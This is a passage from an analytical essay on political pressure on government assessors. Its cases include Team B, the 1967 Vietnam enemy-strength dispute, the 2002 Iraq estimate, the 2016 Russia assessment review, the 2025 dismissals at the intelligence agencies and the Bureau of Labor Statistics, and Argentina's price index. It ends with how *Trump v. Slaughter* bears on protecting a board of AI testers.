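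Both accounts can be true, since an estimate can become much gloomier without reversing its conclusions. It is harder to say how much of the change Team B caused. Work on the estimate had begun before the B teams existed, and some of the military officers contributing to it already shared Pipes's views. Senator Malcolm Wallop, who defended the exercise, thought the dissenters got their space in the text because of events. The Soviet buildup was continuing and would have made the old estimate look wrong even without outside critics.

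Bush took the unusual step of leaving the remaining disagreement open in a further estimate on Soviet objectives. In *Memorandum From the Director of Central Intelligence (Bush)*, he told readers that he wanted to help them understand the argument "rather than to resolve it". The text sets out what the agencies agreed on, including that the Soviets had never accepted mutual assured destruction as a doctrine. It then gives two lines of argument about whether Soviet leaders thought they could achieve decisive superiority. Readers could follow the dispute without having to accept anyone's conclusion, but they could not tell which agencies supported which argument.

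### How the forecasts fared

Team B's forecasts turned out badly. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the total was 235. It criticized the official estimate for expecting only a modest programme for the mobile SS-16 missile, which the Soviet Union never deployed. It thought a test site for nuclear-powered rocket engines was part of a beam-weapons programme. It found no evidence that the Soviet navy had deployed a way of detecting submarines without using sound, but suggested that the navy might have done so unobserved.

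Rovner adds that Team B overestimated the accuracy of two large Soviet missiles, the SS-18 and SS-19. This complicates the Senate committee's praise of the technical panels, because the missile panel had argued that Soviet guidance was better than officially estimated. The committee had judged only how well the two sides worked together and declined to say who was right. Wallop objected at the time that the quality of an estimate depends above all on its accuracy.

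The official estimates then erred in the same direction. Every one from 1978 to 1985 substantially overstated the number of warheads on Soviet land-based missiles, and even the low end of each forecast was too high. Rovner attributes this to Team B, but some of it may have been overcorrection by analysts embarrassed for guessing too low. One participant at a joint meeting of the B teams had said that such errors run in cycles, with underestimates following overestimates, partly because of political pressure.

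### The Pentagon's analysis of Iraq and al-Qaeda

Team B at least had to argue with the analysts it was criticizing. The Pentagon's policy office, under Douglas Feith, did much less of this when it produced an alternative analysis in 2002. Wolfowitz, by then deputy secretary of defense, wanted a fresh look at links between Iraq and al-Qaeda. Feith's staff reviewed the agencies' reporting and prepared a briefing that described a much closer relationship than the agencies accepted. They gave it to the secretary of defense and the director of the CIA in August, and to senior White House staff in September. When they briefed the CIA's director, they left out a slide that criticized how the agencies assessed the evidence.

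In February 2007, the Defense Department's inspector general found that the office's work was neither illegal nor unauthorized, since the department's leaders were entitled to ask for it. But he called it inappropriate because the office had distributed what were in effect intelligence assessments without clearly showing where they differed from the consensus of the intelligence agencies. Feith replied that his staff had been criticizing intelligence, which he said policy officials should do.

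Feith had a point, because a policymaker who is not allowed to question his analysts has to accept whatever they conclude. But the inspector general's objection was about what the readers were told, and Feith's point does not answer it. An official who hears a challenge needs to know that it is a challenge and that the specialists disagree. The specialists also need to hear the criticism so that they can answer it.

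### When a rival team is a real test

Analysts share blind spots. The CIA's economists were wrong about Sihanoukville for five years, and Wohlstetter's figures are hard to attribute to chance. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) argues that some of the faults Team B identified still affect American assessments. Senator Gary Hart's answer to such criticism was that the estimates already had room for dissent, and that the Defense Department had more people working on the 1976 estimate than the CIA did. This is a fair reply to the charge that nobody inside disagreed, but it is less convincing about assumptions that nearly everyone inside shared.

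Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan denied that a rival team has to be balanced. The team's job, he wrote, was to find out why the estimates had been too low, so it made sense to choose people who thought they were, and those who dislike any panel's findings will call it biased. This is a good defence of the team's arguments, because anyone can check them, but it is a weaker defence of the team's verdict. If a panel would have found a greater threat whatever was in the files, a reader learns nothing from its finding one. Wallop wanted separate teams, each making the best case it could. That would have required a second outside panel inclined to see a smaller threat. In 1976 the agencies' own analysts, who held a wide range of views, had to fill that role.

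A fair contest also requires both sides to have the same evidence, enough time to read it, and members of similar standing. The organizers should publish the question, the members and the deadline before work begins. This is usually possible even when the evidence is secret. Pipes's team would have found it hard to drift into reviewing ten years of old estimates if its terms had been public. Secrecy did not protect the exercise, because one-sided accounts of it leaked to the press.

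Someone has to check an assessment's judgments against later events. Team B recommended this for the official estimates, proposing that each include a review of judgments from the previous two to ten years, done by analysts who had not written them. It also wanted new outside teams, perhaps every second year, with different members each time and reports that nobody could revise. Those teams' judgments would need checking too, but only some of them can be checked. The Backfire forecast gave a number and a date, so events could prove it wrong. The claim that Moscow sought dominance was much harder to disprove, because Team B read the missile buildup as evidence for it and Soviet offers of arms control as part of the same plan.

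## Pressure on the judgment itself

An executive that doesn't interfere with the question or the choice of assessors can still press for a particular answer. People who do this rarely write down their reasons, but the American military command in Vietnam did in 1967, when it argued with the CIA about the size of the enemy force.

### The ceiling on enemy numbers in Vietnam

The command, under General William Westmoreland, put enemy strength in South Vietnam at just under 300,000. CIA analysts thought the total was probably about 500,000. Most of the difference was in the count of irregulars, which included guerrillas, village self-defence groups and other militia, many of them part-time. The command had kept its count of irregulars at 112,760 through more than a year and a half of fighting, while the CIA's estimators thought the documentary evidence pointed to 250,000 or 300,000. This account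 comes from the CIA's own history of its Vietnam work, by Harold Ford, a former CIA estimator. He is sympathetic to the agency but quotes the other side's cables.

In August 1967 Westmoreland's deputy, General Creighton Abrams, warned Washington that adding the self-defence forces would raise the total to at least 420,000, although the command had been giving the press a figure of 299,000. "We have been projecting an image of success," he wrote, and he predicted that reporters would draw a gloomy conclusion from the new figure. He wanted the estimate to omit these forces.

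Richard Helms, the CIA's director, wanted a figure that everyone could agree on, and in September he sent his assistant George Carver to Saigon to negotiate one. Carver cabled back that Westmoreland had evidently given an instruction "tantamount to direct order" to keep the total at or below 300,000. Robert Komer, the civilian who ran the pacification programme, told Carver that counting the irregulars would produce a politically unacceptable total. Carver held out for three days and then gave way.

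| Date | Document | Enemy strength |
|---|---|---|
| July 1966 | National Intelligence Estimate | 285,000 to 305,000 |
| May 1967 | Military command's count | 292,000 |
| May 1967 | CIA reply to the State Department | About 500,000, perhaps more |
| August 1967 | Abrams's cable, with self-defence forces | 420,000 to 431,000 |
| September 1967 | Saigon agreement | 249,000, plus 85,000 political cadres; no figure for self-defence forces |
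| November 1967 | Final estimate | 188,000 to 208,000; no figure for self-defence forces |

Compared with the previous year's estimate, the enemy appeared to have lost at least 77,000 men. The new estimate stated that it used different categories, and its discussion section described the enemy's full organization as considerably larger. But the conclusions and the table at the front gave the low figures, and the text repeatedly said that the enemy was getting weaker. A week later Westmoreland told the National Press Club that the enemy was certainly losing. At the end of January 1968 the enemy attacked throughout South Vietnam in the Tet Offensive.

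The military had a reasonable argument about definitions, but the cables show that the command chose its definition because of the total that definition would produce. Part-time village forces are hard to count, and officers could honestly doubt that they mattered much in battle. R. Jack Smith, who ran the CIA's analysis, later said that it would have been dishonest to insist on the higher figure on "spongy" evidence. Carver thought the enemy's failure to follow up the Tet attacks showed that the agreed numbers had been about right. But Colonel Daniel Graham, who defended the ceiling in Saigon, admitted years later that he had never believed it, according to the CIA analyst George Allen. Two of the command's other intelligence officers said much the same under oath in 1984 and 1985, when Westmoreland sued the broadcaster CBS for libel. According to Moïse, a historian of the dispute, the trial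 released a huge amount of information about it.

It is still unclear whether Helms ordered Carver to give in. Some participants remember a cable telling Carver to settle, but Carver said that he had proposed the deal himself. In 1992 Helms could not recall sending any such order. He said Carver already knew his view that the agencies needed an agreed figure and that it "didn't mean a damn" which one. If so, Helms had no need to send a cable. He was also arguing with the military and the White House over whether the bombing of North Vietnam was working, and he may have decided that he could take on only one of the two disputes.

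### A missing paragraph on Soviet intentions

In 1969 the Nixon administration asked Congress to fund Safeguard, a system for shooting down incoming missiles. The Defense Department based its case on a new Soviet missile, the SS-9, which carried three warheads. If each warhead could steer to its own target, the Soviet Union might destroy most American land-based missiles in a single strike. Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, said the warheads could do this. The CIA's analysts concluded from the test data that the warheads could not be guided separately, and they doubted that Soviet leaders were seeking the ability to strike first. According to the CIA's internal history of Helms's directorship, Laird felt that this analysis was helping to defeat Safeguard.

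In June, Henry Kissinger, the president's national security adviser, called in the officials responsible and asked them to reorder the paper and add more argument on both sides of the warhead question. Abbot Smith, who chaired the CIA's Board of National Estimates, rewrote the paper but kept its conclusion. His memorandum a few days later gave no hint of pressure and recorded that nobody had asked for a changed estimate. A U.S. Senate committee under Frank Church investigated the episode and reported in 1976. Three board members told the committee that a White House request for more evidence was normally quite proper, but that they had taken this one as a subtle attempt to change the judgment.

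In September an assistant to Laird told Helms that a paragraph in the next draft contradicted the secretary's public position, and Helms deleted it. The paragraph had called it "highly unlikely" that the Soviet Union would try to achieve a first-strike capability in the period of the estimate. It gave three reasons: the cost would be prohibitive, the technical task was close to impossible, and the United States would notice and match the effort. The State Department's representative put the paragraph back as a footnote, so readers could still find the argument, but as one department's dissent instead of the agreed view.

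William Baroody, the assistant, testified that he was fairly confident he had not specifically pressed Helms to delete anything. They had discussed a disagreement between the CIA and the Pentagon's intelligence agency. Helms saw nothing unusual in the change, because officials on every side pushed for and against sentences in every estimate. That is a believable description of Helms's job, but he acted on an objection that the paragraph contradicted Laird's public statements, which were not evidence about Soviet plans.

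### Papers that Helms held back

In April 1970 CIA analysts finished a long memorandum on Indochina. They judged that heavy bombing and a large ground force in Cambodia could hurt North Vietnam but probably would not stop it from continuing the war. Helms received the draft 13 days before American troops entered Cambodia. The day before they did, he decided not to send it to the White House and suggested his staff look at it again in June.

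The U.S. Senate committee heard two explanations for why Helms held back the April paper. A member of the Board of National Estimates thought Helms would have considered it counterproductive to send the White House such a negative paper. Carver said that Helms knew about the invasion but could not tell his analysts, and feared that a paper written without that knowledge would look foolish. Either explanation fits the April decision. But Helms also held back a June estimate, which the analysts drafted at the State Department's request, this time knowing about the invasion. It was heavily qualified and urged caution about how much the operation had achieved. Carver's explanation does not cover this second decision, though Helms may have thought the estimate premature because the fighting was only just ending.

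Helms no longer remembered his reasons when the committee asked, but he said that a president will stop paying attention to an intelligence chief he has lost confidence in, so the chief has to judge how much paper to send him. John Huizenga, who later chaired the Board of National Estimates, spoke of "invisible pressures" on analysts. He said that in a hostile climate they occasionally tailor their work to please, but more often avoid the difficult subjects altogether.

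People rarely admit to behaving this way, but Pillar describes someone who did. John McCone, an earlier CIA director, had lost standing in the Kennedy White House because his agency had thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to put missiles in Cuba. A few months later, he sent back a pessimistic draft on Vietnam and told the analysts to heed officials who were more hopeful. They revised it accordingly. When events bore out the original draft, McCone apologized to them and promised not to do it again.

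### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

The National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002 said that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. It judged that Iraq, if nobody stopped it, would probably have a nuclear weapon before the end of the decade. Much of the nuclear argument concerned high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy, which the CIA believed were for centrifuges to enrich uranium.

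Several agencies recorded dissents. The State Department's intelligence bureau did not find the evidence for a full nuclear weapons effort compelling. The Energy Department, which employed the government's centrifuge experts, thought the tubes were probably not for centrifuges, although it agreed that Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme. Air Force intelligence doubted that Iraq was building small drones mainly to deliver chemical and biological agents. No agency dissented from the claim that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons.

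American inspectors searched Iraq after the invasion and found no such stockpiles, only some old munitions. They concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed nearly all its chemical weapons in 1991. The tubes were for artillery rockets. The dissenting agencies had been right about the points they disputed but had shared the mistake about chemical and biological weapons.

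In 2004 the Senate's intelligence committee found that most of the estimate's main judgments either overstated the underlying reports or had no support in them. *On the Politicization of Intelligence* (Tomes, 2015) says the committee found no specific case of an official making an analyst change his reporting on Iraq's weapons. In 2005 a commission appointed by President Bush and led by the judge Laurence Silberman and the former senator Charles Robb called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about Iraqi weapons. It also found no analyst who said that political pressure had changed a judgment. The commission had no authority to examine how policymakers had used the intelligence.

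Democrats on the Senate committee objected that politicization could take forms other than outright pressure on analysts. The two parties had agreed to put off the question of how officials had presented the intelligence, and the committee did not publish its answer until 2008. Senator John D. Rockefeller IV then said that the administration had "repeatedly presented intelligence as fact" when it was unsubstantiated or even non-existent. This was a serious charge, but it concerned what officials did with the estimate and does not explain why the analysts got it wrong.

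### What an interview can detect

Pillar objects to looking for arm-twisting because it makes up only a small part of politicization. In his account, analysts know from public speeches what policymakers want, and they usually have no strong argument for concluding otherwise. His example is the night in August 1964 when American destroyers may have come under attack in the Gulf of Tonkin. A National Security Agency historian later called the reading of the intercepted messages an "analytic coin toss". The Johnson administration wanted to announce an attack, and the agency's analysts reported one. Later research suggests that they were wrong. Nobody needed to threaten them, and they may not have known why they favored that reading.

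Rovner describes a possibility between pressure and plain error, which he calls "excessive harmony": analysts are unwilling to challenge what policymakers believe, and policymakers are unwilling to criticize what analysts conclude. Both may want the same policy to succeed, or may simply want to agree. If an investigator asks an analyst in that position whether anyone pressed him, he will truthfully say no.

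The political scientist Robert Jervis was more sceptical that politics explained the Iraq estimate. He noted that French and German intelligence also thought Iraq had such weapons, although their governments opposed the war. American analysts had also resisted much heavier pressure from the administration over al-Qaeda. Still, Jervis suspected that wanting to avoid a clash with policymakers gave analysts a reason not to question their own conclusions. He mainly objected that the inquiries had inferred bad methods from wrong answers. He thought better analysis would have made the estimate less confident but probably would not have reversed it.

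A rough calculation with invented percentages shows how little the interviews could settle. Suppose that, before the inquiries, orders from above, anticipatory compliance and honest error seemed equally likely explanations of the estimate. Suppose also that the chance of investigators finding no analyst who admitted to changing a judgment under pressure was 20% if there had been orders, 80% if there had been anticipatory compliance, and 95% if the error was honest. Once they find none, the probability of orders falls from 33% to 10%, while that of anticipatory compliance rises to 41% and that of honest error to 49%. Other percentages would also make anticipatory compliance more likely, provided interviews are good at exposing orders and poor at exposing anything else. The inquiries were therefore strong evidence against orders from above, but almost no evidence against Pillar's accusation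 of anticipatory compliance.

Other evidence has to separate the remaining two explanations, and for Iraq it points both ways. In late 2000 the agencies judged that Iraq did not appear to have restarted its nuclear programme, but by October 2002 most of them thought that it had. American policy hardened over the same period, so analysts may have been adjusting to it. But the agencies had also learned of the tubes, and after the attacks of September 2001 any agency would have been afraid of missing another threat. The mistaken belief that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons favours honest error, because the State Department's analysts shared it, and they had shown on the nuclear question that they were willing to dissent.

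### The complaint at Central Command

In 2015 about 50 analysts complained formally about intelligence at US Central Command, the military headquarters running the American campaign against Islamic State. They said senior officials had changed their assessments of the group and of al-Qaeda's Syrian branch. Tomes noted at the time that the alleged pressure came from the command's own intelligence managers and not, so far as anyone knew, from policymakers.

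Civilian analysts accused the military of reporting too optimistically on the war against ISIS, as analysts had during the Vietnam War. In *Is Someone Politicizing Intelligence on ISIS?*, Rovner thought the comparison with Vietnam was limited. President Obama had made a much vaguer commitment than Johnson and faced much weaker opposition, so under Rovner's model the White House had little reason to interfere, and he saw no evidence that it had done so. He suggested that the command might be making the reports more optimistic, or that the analysts might be exaggerating the bad news because they wanted the United States to do more. They might also have been using different measures, since a headquarters that counted dead fighters could honestly report success while an analyst who looked at recaptured territory reported failure.

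In early 2017, the Pentagon's inspector general reported finding no systematic effort to distort or suppress intelligence, and did not substantiate the most serious allegation, that senior officers had falsified it. However, the office found that many analysts believed their superiors were distorting their work, and it faulted those superiors for poor communication and weak management of the review process. A task force of House Republicans had concluded in 2016 that the command's reports were consistently more optimistic than events justified. Both findings can be correct, because managers who sincerely believe a campaign is going well will question pessimistic drafts more closely without falsifying anything.

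### Assessors with preferences of their own

The CIA's mistake about the port of Sihanoukville shows how hard it is to tell an analyst's political bias from an honest error. Warner reported that some of the economists did not want to give the military an excuse to widen the war. The CIA's history of Helms's directorship gives a more sympathetic account of them. Their reports were mostly hearsay, and the military was working from the same ones. After an agent obtained the port's warehouse records, the economists raised their estimate above the military's original one. This counts somewhat in their favour, although by then the evidence left them little choice. The two accounts are compatible, because an analyst's preferences have more influence on an estimate when the evidence is poor.

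A much larger dispute concerns the assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election. President Obama ordered the assessment on 6 December 2016, a month after Donald Trump won. The agencies completed the secret version on 30 December and published a shorter one in January 2017. They judged that Vladimir Putin had directed a campaign to undermine faith in American democracy and damage Hillary Clinton, and that he had "aspired" to help Trump win. The CIA and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had high confidence in the last point, but the National Security Agency had only moderate confidence.

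John Ratcliffe, whom Trump had made director of the CIA, ordered a review of this work in May 2025. CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025) criticizes the process heavily:

- The main authors had less than a week to write the draft and less than two days to agree it with other agencies.
- Agency heads shut out the State Department's intelligence bureau and the Defense Intelligence Agency.
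- John Brennan, the CIA's director in 2016, told his staff that the agency heads had reached a strong consensus. This was one business day before the only meeting at which analysts went through the draft together.
- The judgment that Putin "aspired" to help Trump relied mainly on one secret report, which did not merit high confidence.
- The authors left out credible reporting that Putin was more ambivalent about who won.

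The FBI's leaders also insisted on using the Steele dossier, a set of unverified allegations about Trump and Russia that a former British intelligence officer had compiled for Trump's political opponents. The analysts who wrote the assessment and several senior CIA managers opposed this, but Brennan overruled them. The agency heads attached a summary of the dossier as an annex, with a note that the analysts had not used it to reach their conclusions. The main text nevertheless cited the annex in support of the "aspired" judgment.

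Some of the review's findings support the other side. The drafters consistently said they had not felt pressured to reach particular conclusions. The reviewers found much of the work robust and the assessment as a whole defensible, and they confirmed that its reading of the key secret report was the one that best fitted the raw intelligence.

Officials then described the affair in much stronger terms. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Ratcliffe wrote on social media of an "atypical & corrupt process". ODNI (2025), the office that oversees the intelligence agencies, alleged a "treasonous conspiracy" in which Obama and his national security team manufactured intelligence. The office relied partly on a 2020 House intelligence committee report. The Washington Times (2018) had earlier quoted a committee report finding that the CIA's draft went through an "unusually constrained" review.

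Brennan and James Clapper, Director of National Intelligence in 2016, answered in the New York Times. According to Hot Air's *Brennan and Clapper Defend Their Work* (2025), they argued that several long reviews had validated the findings and the analysis. One was by the Senate Intelligence Committee, which called the drafting and coordination of the assessment an "impressive accomplishment". Wiggins (2025) reports that the principal author, now retired, also denies any interference from above on the Russia findings. The Contrarian's *Revisiting the Russia “hoax” was never about finding the truth* points out that the CIA's review never claims anyone falsified intelligence. Betts, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the Trump administration's politicization far outweighs any lapses by intelligence officers. He also doubts that either side will accept the other's reading of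 the evidence.

The review supports a narrower complaint than the officials made. It shows that agency heads hurried the work and overrode their specialists on the dossier, and that one judgment was stated with more confidence than its evidence allowed. It does not show that anyone invented the Russian campaign. Its favourable findings deserve particular weight, because CIA staff wrote them for a director who was looking for faults. That gave the staff a reason to be harsh elsewhere, but many of their criticisms quote emails from 2016. The drafters' statements that they felt no pressure give Brennan's defenders only limited support, because analysts said the same about Iraq and such statements cannot rule out anticipatory compliance.

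### Signs an outsider can check

Pillar thinks very few instances of politicization can be proven, because nobody can show what the same analysts would have written under a different government. But some of its effects leave traces in documents. According to Tomes, Gates told CIA analysts in 1992 to watch for shifts of emphasis during review and for tighter limits on expressing a different view.

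Edits are the most direct evidence of pressure when an investigator can get the drafts. If reviewers are even-handed, about half of their important changes should make a report more welcome to the leadership and half less. Assuming each change is independent of the others, even-handed reviewers would make at least 18 of 20 changes in the welcome direction about once in 5,000 cases. They would make at least 8 of 10 that way about once in 18 cases, so a handful of edits proves little. Managers who are correcting slanted drafts will also edit in one direction, so an investigator has to compare the finished reports with events, or with what other agencies wrote at the time, as the House task force did for Central Command.

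Missing caveats are easier for outsiders to find, because some of the comparisons don't require drafts. Outsiders can compare a report's summary with its body. In the 1967 estimate on Vietnam, this would have revealed the much larger force that the table at the front omitted. They can also compare this year's categories with last year's, and check whether the agency recalculated the old total before announcing a decline. The placement of dissents is also informative, since a judgment in a footnote has usually been overruled. All reports lose some detail in editing, so the sign of pressure is that doubts disappear from one side of the question and survive on the other.

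Uneven standards of proof are harder to see from outside. Pillar describes managers who ask tougher questions about an unwelcome draft and send it back more often. When a draft has to pass several managers, small differences add up, even though no single manager would look biased. If each of four managers approves 95% of welcome drafts and 80% of unwelcome ones, 81% of the welcome drafts get through but only 41% of the unwelcome ones. An inspector with access to the files could count how many drafts of each kind managers sent back for more evidence and how long each draft waited.

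Readers without access to the files can still check a report against its own definitions. An annex to the secret version of the 2016 assessment stated that high confidence generally requires good information from multiple sources, but the judgment about Putin's aspirations emphasized one report. More than 200 officials received that version, and any of them could have compared the two passages.

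## Appointing and dismissing the people who assess

An executive that can replace its assessors has less need to argue with them over drafts. Dismissing an assessor influences later findings, because the remaining assessors learn that they may lose their jobs over an unwelcome result. It does not withdraw the original finding, which was already public in the three best-known American cases of 2025.

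Suppose a body has 100 assessors, each of whom would lose 24 months' pay if the executive dismissed him. Each would accept some loss of pay rather than soften a finding he believed, and the most they would accept is spread evenly from nothing to 12 months' pay. If the assessors put the chance of dismissal for an unwelcome finding at 2%, the expected cost of reporting one is about half a month's pay, and 4 of the 100 would soften it. If the executive then dismisses a colleague and the others raise their estimate to 20%, the expected cost rises to 4.8 months' pay, and 40 of them would soften the finding even though nobody has spoken to them about it.

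The numbers are invented, and the result depends on why the assessors think their colleague lost his job. If the executive shows that he was incompetent, the others have little reason to change their estimate. If it gives a vague reason or none, they will look for the explanation in what he had just reported. An executive with good grounds for a dismissal can therefore frighten the rest of the staff unintentionally if it doesn't explain those grounds.

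Outsiders can compare the date of a dismissal with the date of a finding, but the influence of a loyal appointment is harder to see, because a leader who appoints someone who shares his views seldom has to press that person later. Every president makes some appointments this way, and an appointee can agree with him and still be good at the job. The practice is harder to defend in career posts. In 2025 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's human resources agency, told agencies to ask applicants for nonpartisan jobs to write an essay on how they would advance the president's policies. An assessor who answers such a question promises to support a policy before seeing any evidence about it. Raymond reports in *US judge blocks Trump administration's 'loyalty' question for job applicants* that, according to lawyers for the unions that sued, more than 70,000 job postings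 included the question. OPM defended it as optional. A federal judge in Boston blocked it in September 2026, finding that the government probably had no legitimate interest in applicants' political beliefs.

The executive can also reclassify a career post so that it can dismiss the holder at will. Even if it dismisses nobody, the holder then has more reason to worry about reporting an unwelcome finding.

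### Three American dismissals in 2025

In March 2025 President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a 1798 law, to deport Venezuelans who he said belonged to the gang Tren de Aragua. The act covers invasions by a foreign government, and his proclamation accused the gang of acting at the direction of Nicolás Maduro's regime. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the American intelligence agencies' joint estimates, concluded in a memorandum of 7 April that Maduro's government was probably not directing the gang's operations in the United States. The FBI broadly agreed but thought some Venezuelan officials had helped gang members migrate.

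The New York Times later reported emails in which Joe Kent, acting chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, asked for the memorandum to be rewritten so that it would not be "used against the DNI or POTUS" (Gabbard or Trump). The government released the memorandum on 5 May in response to a freedom of information request. In mid-May, Gabbard dismissed the council's acting chair, Michael Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Her office said she was ending the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence. She also moved the council from CIA headquarters to her own office.

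This case fits Rovner's model well. Trump had publicly committed himself, and judges who read the memorandum could block the deportations. Officials accused Collins of political bias, but they published no evidence that it had affected the memorandum, and bias on his part would not explain why analysts at other agencies agreed with him.

The link between finding and dismissal is weaker at the Defense Intelligence Agency. On 22 June American forces struck three Iranian nuclear sites, and Trump said the strikes had obliterated them. Two days later the press reported an early agency assessment that the strikes had set Iran's programme back by only a few months. The agency had low confidence in the assessment, as one would expect so soon after the attack. The CIA's director said the next day that new intelligence showed damage that would take years to repair, and the Pentagon later estimated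 a delay of one to two years. On 22 August Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, removed the agency's head, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse. Officials cited only a loss of confidence, and Kruse's deputy took over as acting director.

The assessment may not have caused Kruse's dismissal, which came two months later. Hegseth had already removed several other senior officers that year, and on the same day he removed two more who had nothing to do with the assessment. When dismissals are this common, some will follow an unwelcome report by coincidence. Hegseth may also have blamed Kruse for the leak. But officials gave no specific reason, so analysts had to guess, and those who suspected the assessment was the cause had reason to hold back the next early estimate.

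On 1 August the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added 73,000 jobs in July, and it cut its figures for May and June by a total of 258,000. Trump dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. He said publicly that the figures were "rigged" to make him look bad, but offered no evidence. The bureau routinely revises its monthly figures because many employers answer its survey late. Career staff calculate the figures, and the commissioner sees them only when they are final. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same job in his first term, called the dismissal groundless.

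Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said Trump wanted "his own people there" so that the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures would be more reliable. Trump nominated E. J. Antoni of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, to lead the bureau. Antoni had criticized the bureau and suggested suspending its monthly jobs report. The White House withdrew the nomination at the end of September 2025. In January 2026 Trump chose Brett Matsumoto, an economist at the bureau, for the post.

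The bureau kept publishing bad news that autumn. In early September it reported only 22,000 new jobs for August and changed its June figure to a loss. A few days later it said there had probably been 911,000 fewer jobs in March 2025 than it had reported. The jobs report is better evidence than this revision that the dismissal had not distorted the figures, because most of the error being revised dated from the Biden administration and Trump's officials were glad to point it out. The staff had a formula and a publication date fixed in advance, which left them little room to soften the results. Analysts judging Iran's nuclear progress have far more discretion, so the threat of dismissal could affect their work more.

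### Argentina's price index after 2007

Anyone can collect consumer prices, so they are easier to check than intelligence judgments. Argentina offers the best measurement of what happened after a government replaced its statisticians.

Guillermo Moreno, the official who ran price controls under President Néstor Kirchner, wanted to know which shops Argentina's statistics institute, INDEC, used for its consumer price index. The law kept the shops' names secret. In January 2007 the government removed Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the index, and installed a replacement who worked closely with Moreno. INDEC published a figure of 1.1% for January inflation. Bevacqua later said her team's figure had been about 2%.

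The economist Alberto Cavallo began collecting prices from supermarket websites later that year. His *Online and Official Price Indexes* (2013) covers five Latin American countries from October 2007 to March 2011, with one large supermarket in each. A program visited each site every day and recorded the price of every item on sale. Cavallo sorted the items into categories and calculated each category's daily price change as a geometric mean:

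R = (p₁′/p₁ × p₂′/p₂ × … × pₙ′/pₙ)^(1/n)

Here p is an item's price yesterday, p′ is its price today and n is the number of items. If one of three brands of pasta goes up by 10% and the others stay the same, R is the cube root of 1.1, or 1.032, so pasta has gone up by 3.2%. Multiplying the daily values of R together gives an index for the category. Cavallo then averaged the category indexes, using the weights from the official index.

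In Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, the online index stayed close to official inflation. In Argentina it rose by about 20% a year, while the official index rose by about 8%. Over those three years and five months, 100 pesos in a bond linked to the official index would have grown to 130, before interest, while the price of goods that had cost 100 pesos rose to 186 by the online index. The Argentine government had issued many such bonds, so the low official figures saved it money.

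Supermarket websites leave out rent and most services, and their prices may differ from those in small shops. But these limits applied in all five countries, and the two measures differed widely only in Argentina. Venezuela also had price controls and high inflation, so those alone cannot explain Argentina's gap.

The gap shows what a government can achieve once it controls the staff, but not how much fear alone can do. INDEC's new managers also gave orders and changed methods, so some of the gap came from direct pressure and some perhaps from anticipatory compliance, and nobody can tell how much came from each.

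In 2011 the government fined Bevacqua and other private economists who had published higher estimates. The International Monetary Fund censured Argentina over its data in February 2013. A new government took office in December 2015, suspended the index and brought Bevacqua back to rebuild it. It dismissed her about two months later, after she disagreed with her superiors over how long a reliable index would take. INDEC published a new index in June 2016, more than nine years after her first removal, and the Fund lifted its censure that November.

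### The argument for presidential control

The Trump administration argues that the power to remove officials makes government democratic, because voters choose the president and the officials who act for him have to answer to him. The executive order *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (2026) calls the power to remove senior career staff for misconduct or poor performance "essential to protecting democratic self-government". It adds that barely two-fifths of federal supervisors believe they could remove a subordinate for serious misconduct, and only a quarter believe they could do so for serious underperformance.

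This argument is strong for officials who carry out policy, because an official who refuses to enforce a rule can defeat a programme that people voted for. An assessor has no such power, since the president is free to act against the finding. Voters also need honest figures to judge a president's record, and they can hardly rely on those figures if he can dismiss officials for reporting them.

Still, assessors have to answer to somebody. The CIA economists who misjudged the Sihanoukville arms traffic for five years could not be voted out, and a president who distrusts his assessors will stop reading their work. The administration's argument therefore supports removing an assessor whose work is poor, provided somebody checks that the work is poor. In 1953 Astin's critics had to accept an outside review of his bureau's tests. The administration published no comparable review before any of its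 2025 dismissals.

### Removal law after *Trump v. Slaughter*

For 91 years Congress could protect members of some agencies by letting presidents dismiss them only for a stated cause. The Supreme Court had held in *Myers v. United States* (1926) that presidents could generally dismiss executive officers at will. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which concerned President Franklin Roosevelt's dismissal of a Federal Trade Commission member, the Court made an exception for agencies whose duties were mainly "quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative".

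In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, one of the FTC's Democratic members, telling her that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for him by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), overruling whatever was left of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, who must therefore be able to remove anyone who uses part of it, and that Congress may not "saddle him with those with whom he cannot work". The Court also argued that officials protected from removal often just become more subservient to Congress. Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, called the decision "grievously wrong".

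The ruling would have made no difference to McEntarfer, Kruse or the two heads of the National Intelligence Council. The commissioner of labor statistics has a four-year term, but the statute already allowed earlier removal. Neither Kruse nor the council's heads had even a fixed term. The ruling matters more to anyone designing a protected assessment body now. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that Congress probably can no longer protect members of commissions that use executive power from removal without cause. The Court did not fully define that power, but said an agency uses it when it "executes" a mandate from Congress against private parties, for example by issuing binding rules or suing in federal court.

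A body that only tests and reports does none of these things. The Supreme Court left open the possibility that an agency exercising "no part of the executive power" falls outside the rule, so Congress could try to protect a board of AI testers on this ground. That protection would be hard to defend if the board sat inside a department, because the Court also said that the president must be able to remove anyone under his general administrative control. If Congress let the board demand models from companies or block a model's release, the board would be acting against private parties and the argument would fail. A testing body may therefore have to choose between legal power over companies and legal protection from the president.

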